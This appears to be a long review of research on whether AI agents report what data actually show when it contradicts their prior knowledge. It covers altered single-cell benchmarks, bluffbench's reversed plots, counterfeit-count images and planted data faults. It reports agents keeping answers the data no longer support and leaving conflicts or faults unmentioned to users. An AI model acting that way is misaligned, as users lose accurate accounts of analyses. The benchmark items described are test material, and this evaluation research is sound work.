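The second condition, W, is the weakest part of the measure. The Haiku runs also answered PECAM1 after Zhang and Li had deleted it, but they earn credit because they declared the data insufficient. The Opus run described the gap in words but earns no credit because it chose "partially supports" from the menu. An agent can also satisfy W by switching to another gene, even without better evidence for it. Zhang and Li also report a strict variant that counts only an explicit declaration that the data are insufficient.

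### What the agents did

Zhang and Li ran three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line scaffold, and two GPT-5.6 models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent. Each model worked on every version three times. The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 5 once per version in Biomni, a scaffold for biomedical research. The agents had up to 40 minutes and no internet access. Each had to give an answer, rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and say whether the data supported the answer, partially supported it, did not support it or could not determine it. An audit of the study's 2,944 runs found no case of an agent reaching outside its workspace or looking up the answers.

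The table gives percentages for the 18 single-cell questions.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Reports that withdrawn data cannot decide | Follows reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
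| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | no run | 28 | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, and their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41%. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because the models gave the same answer 98% of the time after an edit that preserved the evidence, as often as when they repeated a run on the same file.

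Most of the Claude agents seem to have noticed when the evidence was missing, but few changed their answer because of it. In 35% of these runs, the agent reported that the data could not settle the question, yet 84% of those runs still gave the original answer. Agents claimed full support from the data in only 16% of runs, so in about half they must have settled on partial support. Average confidence fell from 90 to 69, and the typical run took 49 seconds instead of 30.

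On the reversed data, 61% of the Claude runs gave the answer the new data supported. Another 30% kept the original answer, and the rest chose something else.

Haiku had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, even though it was the least accurate agent. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol got every original question right but scored near the bottom on evidence-grounded accuracy. This could be because a model that knows more biology has less need of the file. But six agents are too few to rule out chance, and Haiku's lead comes partly from cases where it changed its answer after data were withdrawn but didn't report that anything was missing. On the strict variant, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

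### How far the numbers reach

With only 18 questions, the percentages are rough. Zhang and Li resampled the questions and got a 95% interval of 39% to 80% for how often Opus follows reversed data. Two questions also allow a second defensible analysis, though leaving them out raises the Claude models' average only from 61% to 65%. Every agent shows a large gap between accuracy and evidence-grounded accuracy, so that finding is much more reliable than the ranking of the agents.

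The questions also seem unusually easy to answer from memory. The Claude models got 83% of them right without data, compared with the 53% that *HeurekaBench* reports for GPT-5 on BAISBench as a whole. This isn't a clean comparison because the models differ, but the way the questions were selected probably contributed to the gap. A question that one statistic can settle is often about a textbook fact. Six of the 18 ask for a marker gene (a gene typical of a particular cell type), and the Claude models answered 96% of those correctly without data. The 41% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for data analysis in general, especially not for questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

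The work appeared as a preprint in October 2026, before peer review. Zhang and Li did not test human scientists, so there is no human rate to compare with the 61%.

Some independent evidence suggests that models can notice a problem in the data without acting on it. Li and Ho (2026), in *GeneBench-Pro*, describe 129 simulated problems, mostly in genetics, that OpenAI built to test long analyses. They examined the reasoning that models reported in selected runs and found that models often spot a warning sign but treat it as a minor data-cleaning issue when it should change the method. One problem uses six fragments of a protein to measure how a gene variant affects the amount of that protein, but two of the fragments respond differently from the rest. GPT-5.5 corrected other faults in the data and then averaged all six, while GPT-5.6 Sol correctly left the two out.

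Li and Ho conclude that stronger models differ from weaker ones more in what they do about the things they notice than in what they notice. Li and Ho chose the excerpts by hand, so little can be inferred from them about how often this happens. An outside reviewer quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) had the less favorable impression that agents "aren't cautious enough about data issues".

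### When the agent has to choose

When a multiple-choice question has no option to abstain, an agent can reasonably choose the expected answer even after the evidence for it has been removed. With PECAM1 deleted from the data, the agent can still check that the other three genes don't mark endothelial cells. Since exam questions normally have a right answer, PECAM1 is then the sensible choice. BAISBench's example prompt also includes a note to agents that some questions "may need some extra knowledge". An agent that answers PECAM1 and adds that the data don't settle the question has arguably done nothing wrong.

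Zhang and Li tested how much the format matters by running the Claude models again with a fifth option, that the provided data are insufficient. The models never chose this option on the original data. On withdrawn data they chose it in 57% of runs, and the share of credit they earned for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) explains that BixBench, an earlier biology benchmark, also has a version with an "insufficient information" option.

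The change is clear in one case where Zhang and Li had deleted the gene TMPRSS2. Sonnet first gave the answer in the key, calling it "a low-confidence extrapolation" that relied partly on prior knowledge. When the fifth option was available, it abstained.

More than half of the apparent failure on withdrawn data therefore comes from the format. The objection doesn't explain the rest, because the agents could always report in a separate field that the data did not support an answer, and in about two-thirds of the runs they didn't. Choosing an answer by elimination is also much riskier in research than in an exam, because the right answer may not be on the list.

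The format explains little for reversed data. The agents abstained in only 6% of those runs, and credit for the original answer fell from 30% to 21%. By the test's standard, abstaining would have been a mistake because the reversed data support an answer.

### When the data contradict a textbook

A scientist who opened the reversed tendon file would probably suspect an error in the file before doubting the textbook. As with the reading of 11.0 from a possibly faulty instrument, the scientist could not tell from the numbers alone which was wrong, but a mix-up in one file is far more likely than a mistake about such well-established biology. The file was in fact wrong, because Zhang and Li had swapped the values themselves.

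One agent, Sonnet, recognised that its data were wrong. The gene RHO is normally active in the rod cells of the eye, but Zhang and Li had changed the data to show its activity in the cone cells. Sonnet found RHO highest in cones, wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods "from known biology". It earned no credit for following the evidence, although its account of the file was correct. The wording of some questions also favours answers based on prior knowledge. The tendon question asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells, which sounds more like a question about the original study than about the numbers in the file.

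Prior knowledge is also useful in real analysis. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 23 problems that a panel of human experts had failed to solve. The best Claude model solved 30% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some by combining prior knowledge of biological mechanisms with analysis of the data. Anthropic, which was testing its own models, found prior knowledge overwhelmingly helpful but reports one case in which it misled Claude.

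But distrust of the file probably wasn't the main reason agents kept the original answer, since most of the runs that kept it never mentioned a conflict. The agents were also only slightly more willing to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells (67%, against 61% overall). Still, only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer claimed that the data fully supported it. A good response would have reported that the file points to PAX7, that this contradicts well-established biology, and that someone should check the labels. Keeping PECAM1 would then be defensible, but without that explanation the user wouldn't know that anything is wrong.

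### Hiding the gene names

Zhang and Li also tried to separate what the agents knew from what they could analyse. On ten questions that involve genes, they replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in the data as well as in the question. The numbers stayed the same, and the reference statistic still supported the same options. Tests with charts use neutral labels as a control for a similar reason. The results for the three Claude models, in per cent, were:

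| Measure | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Correct with the original data | 94 | 91 |
| Follows reversed data | 58 | 93 |
| Credit for the original answer on withdrawn data | 79 | 52 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

Without data, the models now did about as well as guessing among four options, but with data they did almost as well as before and nearly always followed the reversed evidence. The two GPT models improved in the same way. The models could still recognise the study from its background description on one of the ten questions, but leaving that question out makes little difference.

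The agents analysed the same numbers correctly once the names were removed, so an inability to analyse the reversed file cannot explain why they had kept the original answer. Their knowledge of the genes, or some other cue in the names, must have made the difference. Zhang and Li call competition from prior knowledge an important explanation, but do not claim it is the only one.

The experiment cannot show whether the agents were wrong to rely on that knowledge. An agent that names PECAM1 regardless of the data will follow the data once it no longer recognises the gene. So will an agent that had sensibly concluded that the labels were mixed up, because data labelled with codes don't contradict anything it knows about genes. Both kinds of agent would produce the jump from 58% to 93%, and only what the agents wrote about the conflict can distinguish them.

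Agents followed the reversal in 62% of runs where they had given the right answer without data, and in 57% of the others. This result fits less well with the simple account that memory overrides the data, because agents should then be most resistant on questions they can answer from memory. The comparison mixes different kinds of questions, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with codes.

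Tests can also keep AI systems from answering from memory by using simulated data or simulated worlds with altered physical laws. Zhang and Li chose four of GeneBench-Pro's public problems in which an edit changes the right answer by an exact rule. For example, swapping the patients' samples with the controls' should reverse the sign of the difference between the two groups.

The Claude models' answers changed according to the rule in 53% of cases. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so much of the inconsistency is ordinary variation between runs. With little to remember, the agents seem to have followed the data as well as their unsteady analysis allowed. But withdrawn evidence remained a problem. In two of the four problems, Zhang and Li shuffled the data so that the genetic signal disappeared, and no Claude run reported the loss. The agents fitted a model and presented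 an estimate of no effect, as if the data could answer the question.

### What scores and judges reward

A benchmark that compares answers with a fixed key cannot detect whether a conclusion follows the data. Zhang and Li calculated how likely a run that follows the reversed data is to outscore one that doesn't. A value of 1 would mean that the run following the data always scores higher, and 0.5 would mean that following it makes no difference. Under the benchmark's own scoring, the value was 0.11, so runs that ignored the reversed data usually scored higher.

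Many evaluations also use a language model as a judge, which reads the agent's trace as well as its answer. In principle, a judge could credit a sound analysis that contradicts the answer key. Zhang and Li gave two judges the question, the key and a shortened trace, without telling them that anyone might have edited the data. On the same measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.10, no better than simple matching.

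In one example, every sample of deep tooth decay had been removed from a dataset. Agents in three scaffolds noted that the samples were missing, then used general knowledge about the gene to give the answer in the key. All three received full marks on the benchmark and 7 out of 10 from the Opus judge.

This result is partly due to the test's design. The answer key was written for the original data, so any evaluator that relies on it will penalise an agent for following the edited file. Nobody normally runs benchmarks on reversed data, but the key and the data can also disagree by accident, as they did in the four questions that Zhang and Li had to drop. In such cases, an evaluator that relies on the key penalises an agent for doing the analysis properly.

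The judges did considerably better when Zhang and Li told them that matching the key was not enough and that they must give low scores to answers the agent's own analysis did not support. The measure rose to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT-5.6-Sol, and the scores for the three tooth-decay runs fell from 7 to 3. The judges still gave some credit to answers that the data no longer supported. Oddly, the agents' own reports distinguished the cases well without any such fix. Of the runs that followed the reversed data, 84% claimed full support from it, compared with 13% of the runs that kept the original answer.

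The simulated problems had the opposite fault, because their grading was too strict to show whether an agent had followed the data. An answer passes only if every number falls within a set tolerance. In one problem, the true difference was 2.40, which became −2.40 when Zhang and Li swapped the two groups. Opus answered 1.87 and then −1.87. It followed the change exactly but scored zero both times, the same as an agent that ignored the change. Giving separate credit for answers that change correctly would fix this, though it wouldn't measure whether the original estimate was accurate.

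These repairs address different failures. The option to abstain helps when evidence is missing, stricter instructions help mainly when the evidence supports the opposite conclusion, and credit for movement helps only where the right answer changes by a known rule. Zhang and Li recommend that benchmarks include two more versions of every question, one with the data withdrawn and one with the data reversed, and publish the accuracy without data next to the usual score. This would take a lot of work and computation, because they had to build and check each version by hand, and every version needs its own full run of the agent.

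## Do models report what a chart shows when it contradicts their expectations?

An agent that answered PECAM1 from Zhang and Li's reversed file could be defended, since the file really was wrong. Charts allow a stricter test, because the right answer doesn't depend on whether the data are sound. If a user asks what a chart shows and its points slope upwards, the right answer is "upwards". An agent that doubts the data can say so, but it should still report the upward slope.

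### A gorilla in the data

An early experiment of this kind tested students. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, invented a dataset of the body mass index and one-day step count of 1,786 people. A plot of one against the other shows a gorilla waving at the viewer.

Yanai and Lercher asked one group of students to test three hypotheses, such as whether women who walked more had a lower body mass index, and to add anything else they could conclude. They asked the second group only what it concluded from the data. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a reanalysis of the experiment, 14 of 19 students in the first group missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of 14 in the second. By that reanalysis, the results are about 5.9 times as likely if having a hypothesis makes students miss the gorilla as if it makes no difference. This is modest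 evidence, about 2.6 bits.

Many of the students who missed the gorilla probably never made the plot that would have shown it. The three hypotheses can be tested without a plot, and students in that group very often didn't draw one. Not plotting the data is a failure at the first of the six steps.

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post, tested ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same data, with only the open question. Both drew scatter plots and then reported averages and other summary statistics, without remarking on the plot's strange shape. When the blogger uploaded an image of the plot and asked again, ChatGPT wrote that the points had "unintentionally formed an artistic pattern". Claude wrote that the points formed curves and lines, that the data looked artificial, and that any conclusions needed caution.

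Neither model named the gorilla, but Claude's second answer would have been enough for a scientist, who needs to know that the data are not real measurements. Claude may have given its first answer without seeing the plot, because it had drawn the plot by writing code for an interactive dashboard and the blogger uploaded a picture only afterward. The post reports one conversation with each model, so its evidence is anecdotal.

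### How bluffbench works

*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes a test in which the large language model (LLM) does receive the picture. Couch and Altman work at Posit, a data science software company, and noticed the problem while building AI assistants that draw and interpret plots. Their test, bluffbench, gives a model some data and a single tool for drawing plots. The model draws a plot and then has to describe it.

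One of the datasets, mtcars, comes with the programming language R and lists attributes of several car models. More powerful cars generally travel fewer miles on a gallon of fuel, so a plot of fuel economy against horsepower slopes downwards. Before the model starts, the testers secretly change every horsepower figure:

new horsepower = highest horsepower in the dataset − old horsepower

In the altered data, the most powerful car has a horsepower of 0, and the least powerful car has the highest figure. The correlation between horsepower and fuel economy is as strong as before but has the opposite sign, so the points slope upwards. In the excerpts that Couch and Altman published, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each plotted the altered data and reported that fuel economy falls as horsepower rises, which GPT-5 called a "clear negative association".

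The benchmark has three conditions, and the last column gives the range of scores for those three models.

| Condition | What the model plots | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Altered famous data | well-known datasets such as mtcars, secretly changed | under 10% |
| Suggestive names | new data whose labels suggest a relationship that isn't there | 50–65% |
| Neutral names | new data with labels such as x and y | 67–85% |

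The neutral condition helps separate poor vision from interference from prior knowledge. A model that couldn't read scatter plots would do badly in all three conditions, but one that reads them well and still relies on its expectations would do well only in the neutral condition, where the labels create no expectations. It would do worst on datasets it knows from training.

The scores fit the second description, and the contrast is sharper for newer models. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) reports neutral-condition scores of 100% for GPT-5.2, 92% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus reached 100% when it received only the image and didn't have to write the plotting code. But when the testers altered a famous dataset of diamond prices so that larger diamonds cost less, none of the three models ever reported that prices fell as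 size increased.

This control is looser than Zhang and Li's, which replaced gene names with codes and changed nothing else. The neutral plots in bluffbench show different data from the plots in the other conditions, and Altman and Couch chose straightforward ones, so some of the gap could come from the other plots being harder.

The condition with suggestive names is closer to ordinary work. One of its datasets lists the weekly study hours and exam scores of 75 students. There is essentially no trend, except that students who studied for 20 to 25 hours did far better than everyone else. Couch and Altman would want an analyst to ask whether this came from a fault in the data or, say, an assisted study programme that ran for those hours. All three models mentioned the high-scoring group. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote that more study went with slightly better scores on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested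 only that other factors might be involved. Because bluffbench scores the description of the plot, it doesn't measure whether a model would go on to investigate.

### From 9% to 73%

Scores on the altered famous datasets rose quickly over the following months. Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, list the models that set a new record when they came out:

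| Model | Released | Correct on altered famous data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

(The same post describes all the original scores as single digits, which doesn't quite match the 12% for Sonnet 4.5.)

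The original version of this condition ran each model three times on each of 11 datasets. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/33, which fits that design. If the design stayed the same, Fable 5 described 24 of 33 plots correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22, a gap too small to rank the top two with confidence. Three runs on one dataset also tend to succeed or fail together, so the scores are less certain than they would be with 33 separate datasets. But a rise from three correct descriptions to 24 is much too large to be due to chance.

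Fable 5's score also includes answers from another model. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 as being about biology or certain other sensitive subjects, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. According to Couch and Altman, this happened in almost all the cases counted as Fable 5's failures. Fable 5 itself therefore seems to have made very few mistakes, but its own score can't be calculated without knowing how many of the correct answers came from Opus.

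Other outside testers had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that flagged requests to Anthropic's API returned a refusal, and that testers could either count the refusal as a failure or have Opus 4.8 retry the request. Two testers could therefore publish different scores for the same model.

Gemini 3 Pro is missing from the list of records. Altman and Couch found that it often plotted synthetic data it had generated instead of the data provided, much as AI Scientist v2 had done with its datasets. They don't think its score reflects its ability to read plots.

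### Models that overruled a correct description

Before the scores improved, Altman and Couch tried to raise them by changing how the models worked. Couch had already reported that telling a model to look at the plot and set aside its prior knowledge made little difference. The later attempts made larger changes, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5.

One intervention had the model write a memo to itself before answering. The memo had to ignore the axis labels and describe only the visual elements of the plot, as though the model knew nothing about the subject. The model could then use any knowledge it had in its final answer. With suggestive names, the memo raised accuracy to 92%. On the altered famous datasets, neither the memo nor extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, helped much. No intervention in this set raised accuracy on those datasets above about 10%.

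Altman and Couch also gave the plot to a second copy of the same model, which had no access to the conversation and had instructions to ignore the labels and describe the visual pattern. The main model received this description instead of the picture. The descriptions were mostly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them. In one run on the diamond data, the copy correctly reported that price fell with size, and the main model then reported that it rose.

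This is stronger evidence against poor vision as the main problem than the neutral condition was, because the copy read the same plots that the main model got wrong. It also places the failure after the first step, since the main model usually had the correct trend in words, with no picture to misread, and still reported the expected one.

In the last of these experiments, the testers began the main model's reply with the copy's correct description, so that the model had to continue as if it had written those words. It mostly went on to contradict them. Scores rose, but largely because the scorer gave credit for the inserted sentences. A reply can therefore contain a correct statement of the anomaly without the model having registered it.

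Bayes' rule partly justifies the models' answers. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that a plot of fuel economy against horsepower in mtcars slopes downwards, and that it reads the direction of a slope correctly 99% of the time. Seeing an upward slope once favours "upwards" by 99 to 1, so the odds are still about 100 to 1 that the plot slopes downwards and the model misread it. A model that sometimes misreads slopes and has a very strong expectation can therefore be more likely to be right if it reports the slope it expected.

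But the same calculation is also a reason to look again. Two independent looks would bring the odds to about even, and a third would make them nearly 100 to 1 in favour of the upward slope. Looks by copies of one model are not fully independent, and bluffbench offers no tool for calculating a correlation, which would settle the question. A research agent that can run code can usually calculate one, so the defence usually does not apply to it. Nor does the defence apply to a model that had a contrary description and did not tell the user about the conflict.

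Telling models to ignore labels and context would be a poor permanent remedy because, as Altman and Couch point out, analysts need that information, for instance to realise that a plot must be wrong. They want a model that can question a plot using what it already knows, but also correct its beliefs when the plot shows they are wrong. By mid-2026, newer models had raised the scores far more than any of these interventions had.

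### Dogs with five legs

The same pattern appears in pictures of familiar things. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of animals, logos, flags, chessboards and other subjects, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the legs or stripes. All five scored 100% on the unaltered images, but they averaged 17% on the altered ones and only 2% on animals' legs.

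Low scores alone would not show that expectations were to blame, since counting is hard for these models in general. Vo and colleagues therefore also measured a bias rate, the share of answers that match the familiar number. It was 76%, which is far more than random miscounting would produce. They also trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of such models, and it got the leg counts right 95% of the time. So the information about the extra leg was there, as it was in the accurate descriptions from the second copy in bluffbench. (The classifier needs access to a model's internals, which companies don't give for the five models in the main test, so this result presumably comes from others.)

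Erasing the background of the altered images raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Vo and colleagues take this as a sign that the background prompts the familiar answer. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, helped very little.

Expectations can also come from the image itself. In one task, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell, which a scientist would call an outlier. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers gave the number that would have fitted the pattern. Knowledge from training can't explain these errors, because no model could have known the grids beforehand.

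Newer models do better on such images, though the improvement looks smaller than on charts. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images. Each pair had a normal image and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy was 92% on the normal images and 50% on the altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on altered images, the model gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 97% on normal images and 48% on altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, a model anyone can download, scored highest on the altered images, at 65%.

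These scores come from models with reasoning switched off, so they are only loosely comparable with bluffbench's. But when Alzahrani and colleagues also tested four of the models with reasoning on, accuracy on the altered images rose by less than four points on average. A warning that some images were digitally altered raised accuracy by about four points across all 16 models.

Models missed removals more often than additions. They gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when an edit had removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, and 22–36% of the time when it had added something. This resembles Zhang and Li's result for deleted data, although detecting a missing leg is very different from detecting a missing gene.

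### Would people do better?

Couch and Altman write that any human data scientist would probably score near 100% on all three conditions of bluffbench. They haven't measured this, and people do miss things in plots. *Jurassic Mark* (2021) reports that people looking at scatter plots showed inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view while attending to something else. Participants judged how coloured crosses were arranged in a quick series of seven plots. Some series included a plot with a dinosaur in it.

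The dinosaur and gorilla experiments are a poor guide to how people would score on bluffbench, because the participants were busy with another task and some of the students never drew the plot. In bluffbench, the model has just drawn a plot and only has to describe it. A data scientist would very likely notice that the slope in the mtcars plot is the opposite of what they'd expect, but a careful tester would still check whether people notice, especially in less obvious cases such as the study hours.

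People have also been tested on altered images. Alzahrani and colleagues showed each image for a few seconds to 25 people and took the majority answer, which was correct for 97.5% of the altered images. Taking the majority somewhat overstates how well people do compared with the models, which each answered alone. If each person were independently right 70% of the time, a majority of 25 would still be right about 98% of the time. Vo and colleagues, who also limited the time, report human scores between about 45% and 96% on their test. Even the lowest score is well above the 17% average of the models they tested.

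### Have the models learned the test?

Posit has published bluffbench, its logs and several posts about it, so newer models may have been trained on this material. Couch and Altman acknowledge this and worry that a model might behave differently because it recognises an evaluation. More simply, a model might have learned that the test reverses the patterns in famous datasets, and describe them that way without looking at the chart.

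Posit (2026) described a harder version of the trick in July. The testers told the model about the trick and asked it to alter the data itself, then tampered with the plot so that it still showed the original relationship. A model that had merely learned to report the opposite of the textbook would have failed, because the textbook relationship was now the right answer. The models reliably noted that the plot looked as if nobody had altered the data.

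Posit gives no scores for this experiment, but the result makes a memorised answer unlikely. Newer models may still have learned to check for unexpected data whenever a prompt resembles the published ones, and the conversation about altering the data would have made any model more likely to check.

Posit also tried the original trick in longer, more realistic sessions, in which the model first did some unrelated analysis and the messages contained the clutter that scaffolds insert. The testers were surprised that the trick generally no longer fooled models there either, and they say this "somewhat alleviated" the fear that models had memorised the test. A month earlier, Couch and Altman had written that even the most capable models still struggled to notice counterintuitive patterns in long, messy sessions. The July result deserves more weight, at least for patterns as plain as a reversed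 slope, because it comes from an experiment designed to test this. Posit has since moved on to subtler faults in the data with a second test, bluffbench2.

### Posit's own assistant

Posit has a commercial interest in some of these results because it develops a data-analysis agent, Posit Assistant. Couch and Altman compared the assistant's scaffold with bluffbench's usual minimal one, using the condition with suggestive names. The same models scored higher in Posit's scaffold, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did about equally well in both. They also report that Posit Assistant did better than another popular coding agent, which they don't name.

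The comparison gives little evidence about what helped. Couch and Altman attribute the gain to "some confluence of factors" in the assistant's prompts, but did not test the factors one by one. The people who built the assistant also knew the benchmark, so they could have unintentionally fitted the prompts to it. And the minimal scaffold has no system prompt (the standing instructions a scaffold gives a model), which makes it a weak baseline for any finished product.

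Posit's commercial interest doesn't explain the main findings nearly as well. The early results were bad news for a company building such assistants, and university researchers with no connection to its products found the pattern in the images. Posit does use the results to argue that people should supervise data agents closely, and it designs its own agents to be supervised that way. The code for bluffbench is public, so anyone can rerun it to check the scores. The assistant's scaffold isn't public, although Posit has instructed the assistant to show its prompts to users who ask.

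## Do models notice when the data themselves are faulty?

In bluffbench, the altered plots contradicted what models had learned about cars or diamonds. More often, an analyst meets data that are wrong but don't contradict established knowledge. The working assumption is then that the data are sound, and usually nothing in the task gives a reason to doubt it. For example, a user who asks for a plot of cholesterol against age may not know that a program made up some of the values.

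| Fault | How it arises | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | an instrument keeps returning its last reading | a long run of identical values |
| Bad join | someone combines two tables by matching the wrong rows | duplicated rows, or one patient's results next to another's age |
| Swapped columns | two measurements change places in part of the file | a group of points far from the rest |
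| Mixed units | some rows are in pounds and others in kilograms | two separate bands of points |
| Imputed values | a program fills gaps with predictions from a fitted line | points that lie exactly on a line |

Faults in the data can invalidate a conclusion even when the data look normal. For example, imputed values can make a relationship look tighter than it does in the real measurements. To notice them, an agent has to know that real measurements scatter around a trend, but it doesn't need medical knowledge.

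*Agon* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system, gives an example from robotics. A trained control program never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was reported as completing normally, and the research system did not notice. One anecdote can't show how often this happens. To measure that, testers plant faults themselves, so they know exactly what there is to find.

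### A faint fault in an ordinary session

Posit designed bluffbench2, which it released in July 2026, to resemble everyday work. Each test runs as follows:

1. The model acts as a coding agent that can run R code and draw plots. Its general instructions tell it to prioritise correctness and clear communication.
2. The user makes a few requests that have nothing to do with the fault, such as loading a file or summarising a column. The messages also contain automatic reminders of the kind that real scaffolds insert.
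3. The user asks for a plot in which a subtle fault is visible.
4. The model earns a full point if it mentions the fault in its reply. If it doesn't, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?", and a mention at that stage earns half a point.

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest scores, at 16%. Since a late mention earns half a point, each model must have mentioned the fault in between 16% and 32% of the tests. In the rest, it never mentioned the fault, even after the user asked what the plot showed.

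Posit thinks the models mostly fail to see these faults, rather than seeing them and not mentioning them. When the testers made a fault slightly more obvious, models tended to point it out consistently. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 reliably mentioned a cluster of odd points in an earlier version of one scatterplot, where the cluster was slightly denser. The low scores after the follow-up question also fit this view, because the question gave models a second chance to mention a fault they had seen but thought too minor to bring up.

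Neither observation is conclusive. A more pronounced fault also looks more important, which could by itself make a model more willing to mention it, and the follow-up question isn't about problems. An agent can also find faults without looking at the plot. A short script could show that all the cholesterol values from one clinic lie exactly on a line, but an agent will write that script only if it suspects something or routinely checks new data.

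The models sometimes drew a fitted line through the data without being asked, and they seemed much less likely to notice the fault when they did. The line could cover points that a program had placed on it, or lead the model to focus its description on the trend. But the models chose when to add a line, so they may have done so more often on plots whose faults were already harder to see.

The 16% depends on how subtle the testers made the faults, so it doesn't estimate the share of real faults that a model would miss. Posit expects an attentive data analyst to excel at the test, but gives no human scores.

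### Tables with a warning attached

If poor vision is the main obstacle, models should do better with tables, where they can read the numbers directly. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still calculate the right answer when a table contains planted faults. Data science experts supplied 53 questions about clean tables from areas such as health and education. Programs then added one of five kinds of fault, altering at most a tenth of the rows. Versions of the tables in different sizes brought the total to 2,980 test cases.

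Suppose a model has to calculate the average fare per mile of some taxi rides, and one ride has a fare of −1.00. If the model includes this ride, its average will be wrong. The program also makes a repaired version of each faulty table, and the answer calculated from the repaired version counts as correct.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the nine models that Gu and colleagues tested, when the models could run code.

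| Table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 85 | 98 |
| Inconsistent formatting (22 lbs, 22 pounds) | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| Implausible outliers | 83 | 65 | 60 |
| Placeholder values (−1, TEST) | 55 | 55 | 42 |
| Missing values | 51 | 74 | 38 |
| Contradictions between columns | 41 | 45 | 30 |

Contradictions between columns, such as a ride that ends before it begins, caused these models the most trouble. Each value looks normal by itself, so a model has to compare columns to find the fault.

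The instructions told every model to watch for all five kinds of fault, so these scores don't measure unprompted noticing. They also combine noticing with repair. If a patient's body mass index is missing but the height and weight are recorded, the correct repair is to calculate it. A model that notices the gap but deletes the row can get the wrong answer. With code, o4-mini was right 68% of the time when the correct repair was to delete rows and 45% when it had to reconstruct a value. A model that deletes every incomplete row by default can also be right without noticing a specific fault.

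RADAR's published scores are for models available in 2025. Newer models can usually find a fault in a table when the question points to it. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) asks models directly about patterns planted in public datasets. For example, one question states that some rows have outcomes inconsistent with similar records and asks which column marks those rows. Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 83.8% of the data-quality questions correctly overall, with individual scores from 77.6% to 86.8%.

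Fable 5 scored 85.5% on that test and 16% on bluffbench2. The direct question probably explains some of the gap, since the model doesn't have to suspect a fault on its own, but the two tests also use different faults and one relies on plots. The scores show only that a model's ability to find a fault when asked is a poor guide to whether it will find one unasked.

### Problems that nobody mentions

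In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, made a cleaner comparison by keeping the data the same and changing what the user says about them. Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has ten groups of tasks in which an agent prepares raw files for analysis. Each group contains hidden problems in the task setup. For example, a file may cover only part of the period the user wants, or its documentation may describe the wrong format.

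In one version of each task, the user says nothing about these problems, while in others the user points to one of them. A program checks the data the agent produces and separately searches its written answer for key phrases that show it warned the user. An agent that works around a problem without mentioning it gets credit for the data but not for the warning.

Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 57% of the problems that the user hadn't mentioned. In the versions with hints, it flagged 76% of the problems it was supposed to report. Its misses depended heavily on the kind of problem. Haiku missed only one of 19 cases in which units needed converting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none. But when the documentation didn't match the file, Haiku missed all 18 cases and Sonnet missed 18 of 19. Analysts routinely check whether units need converting, whereas an agent that has worked out a file's real format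 may see no reason to tell the user that the documentation was wrong.

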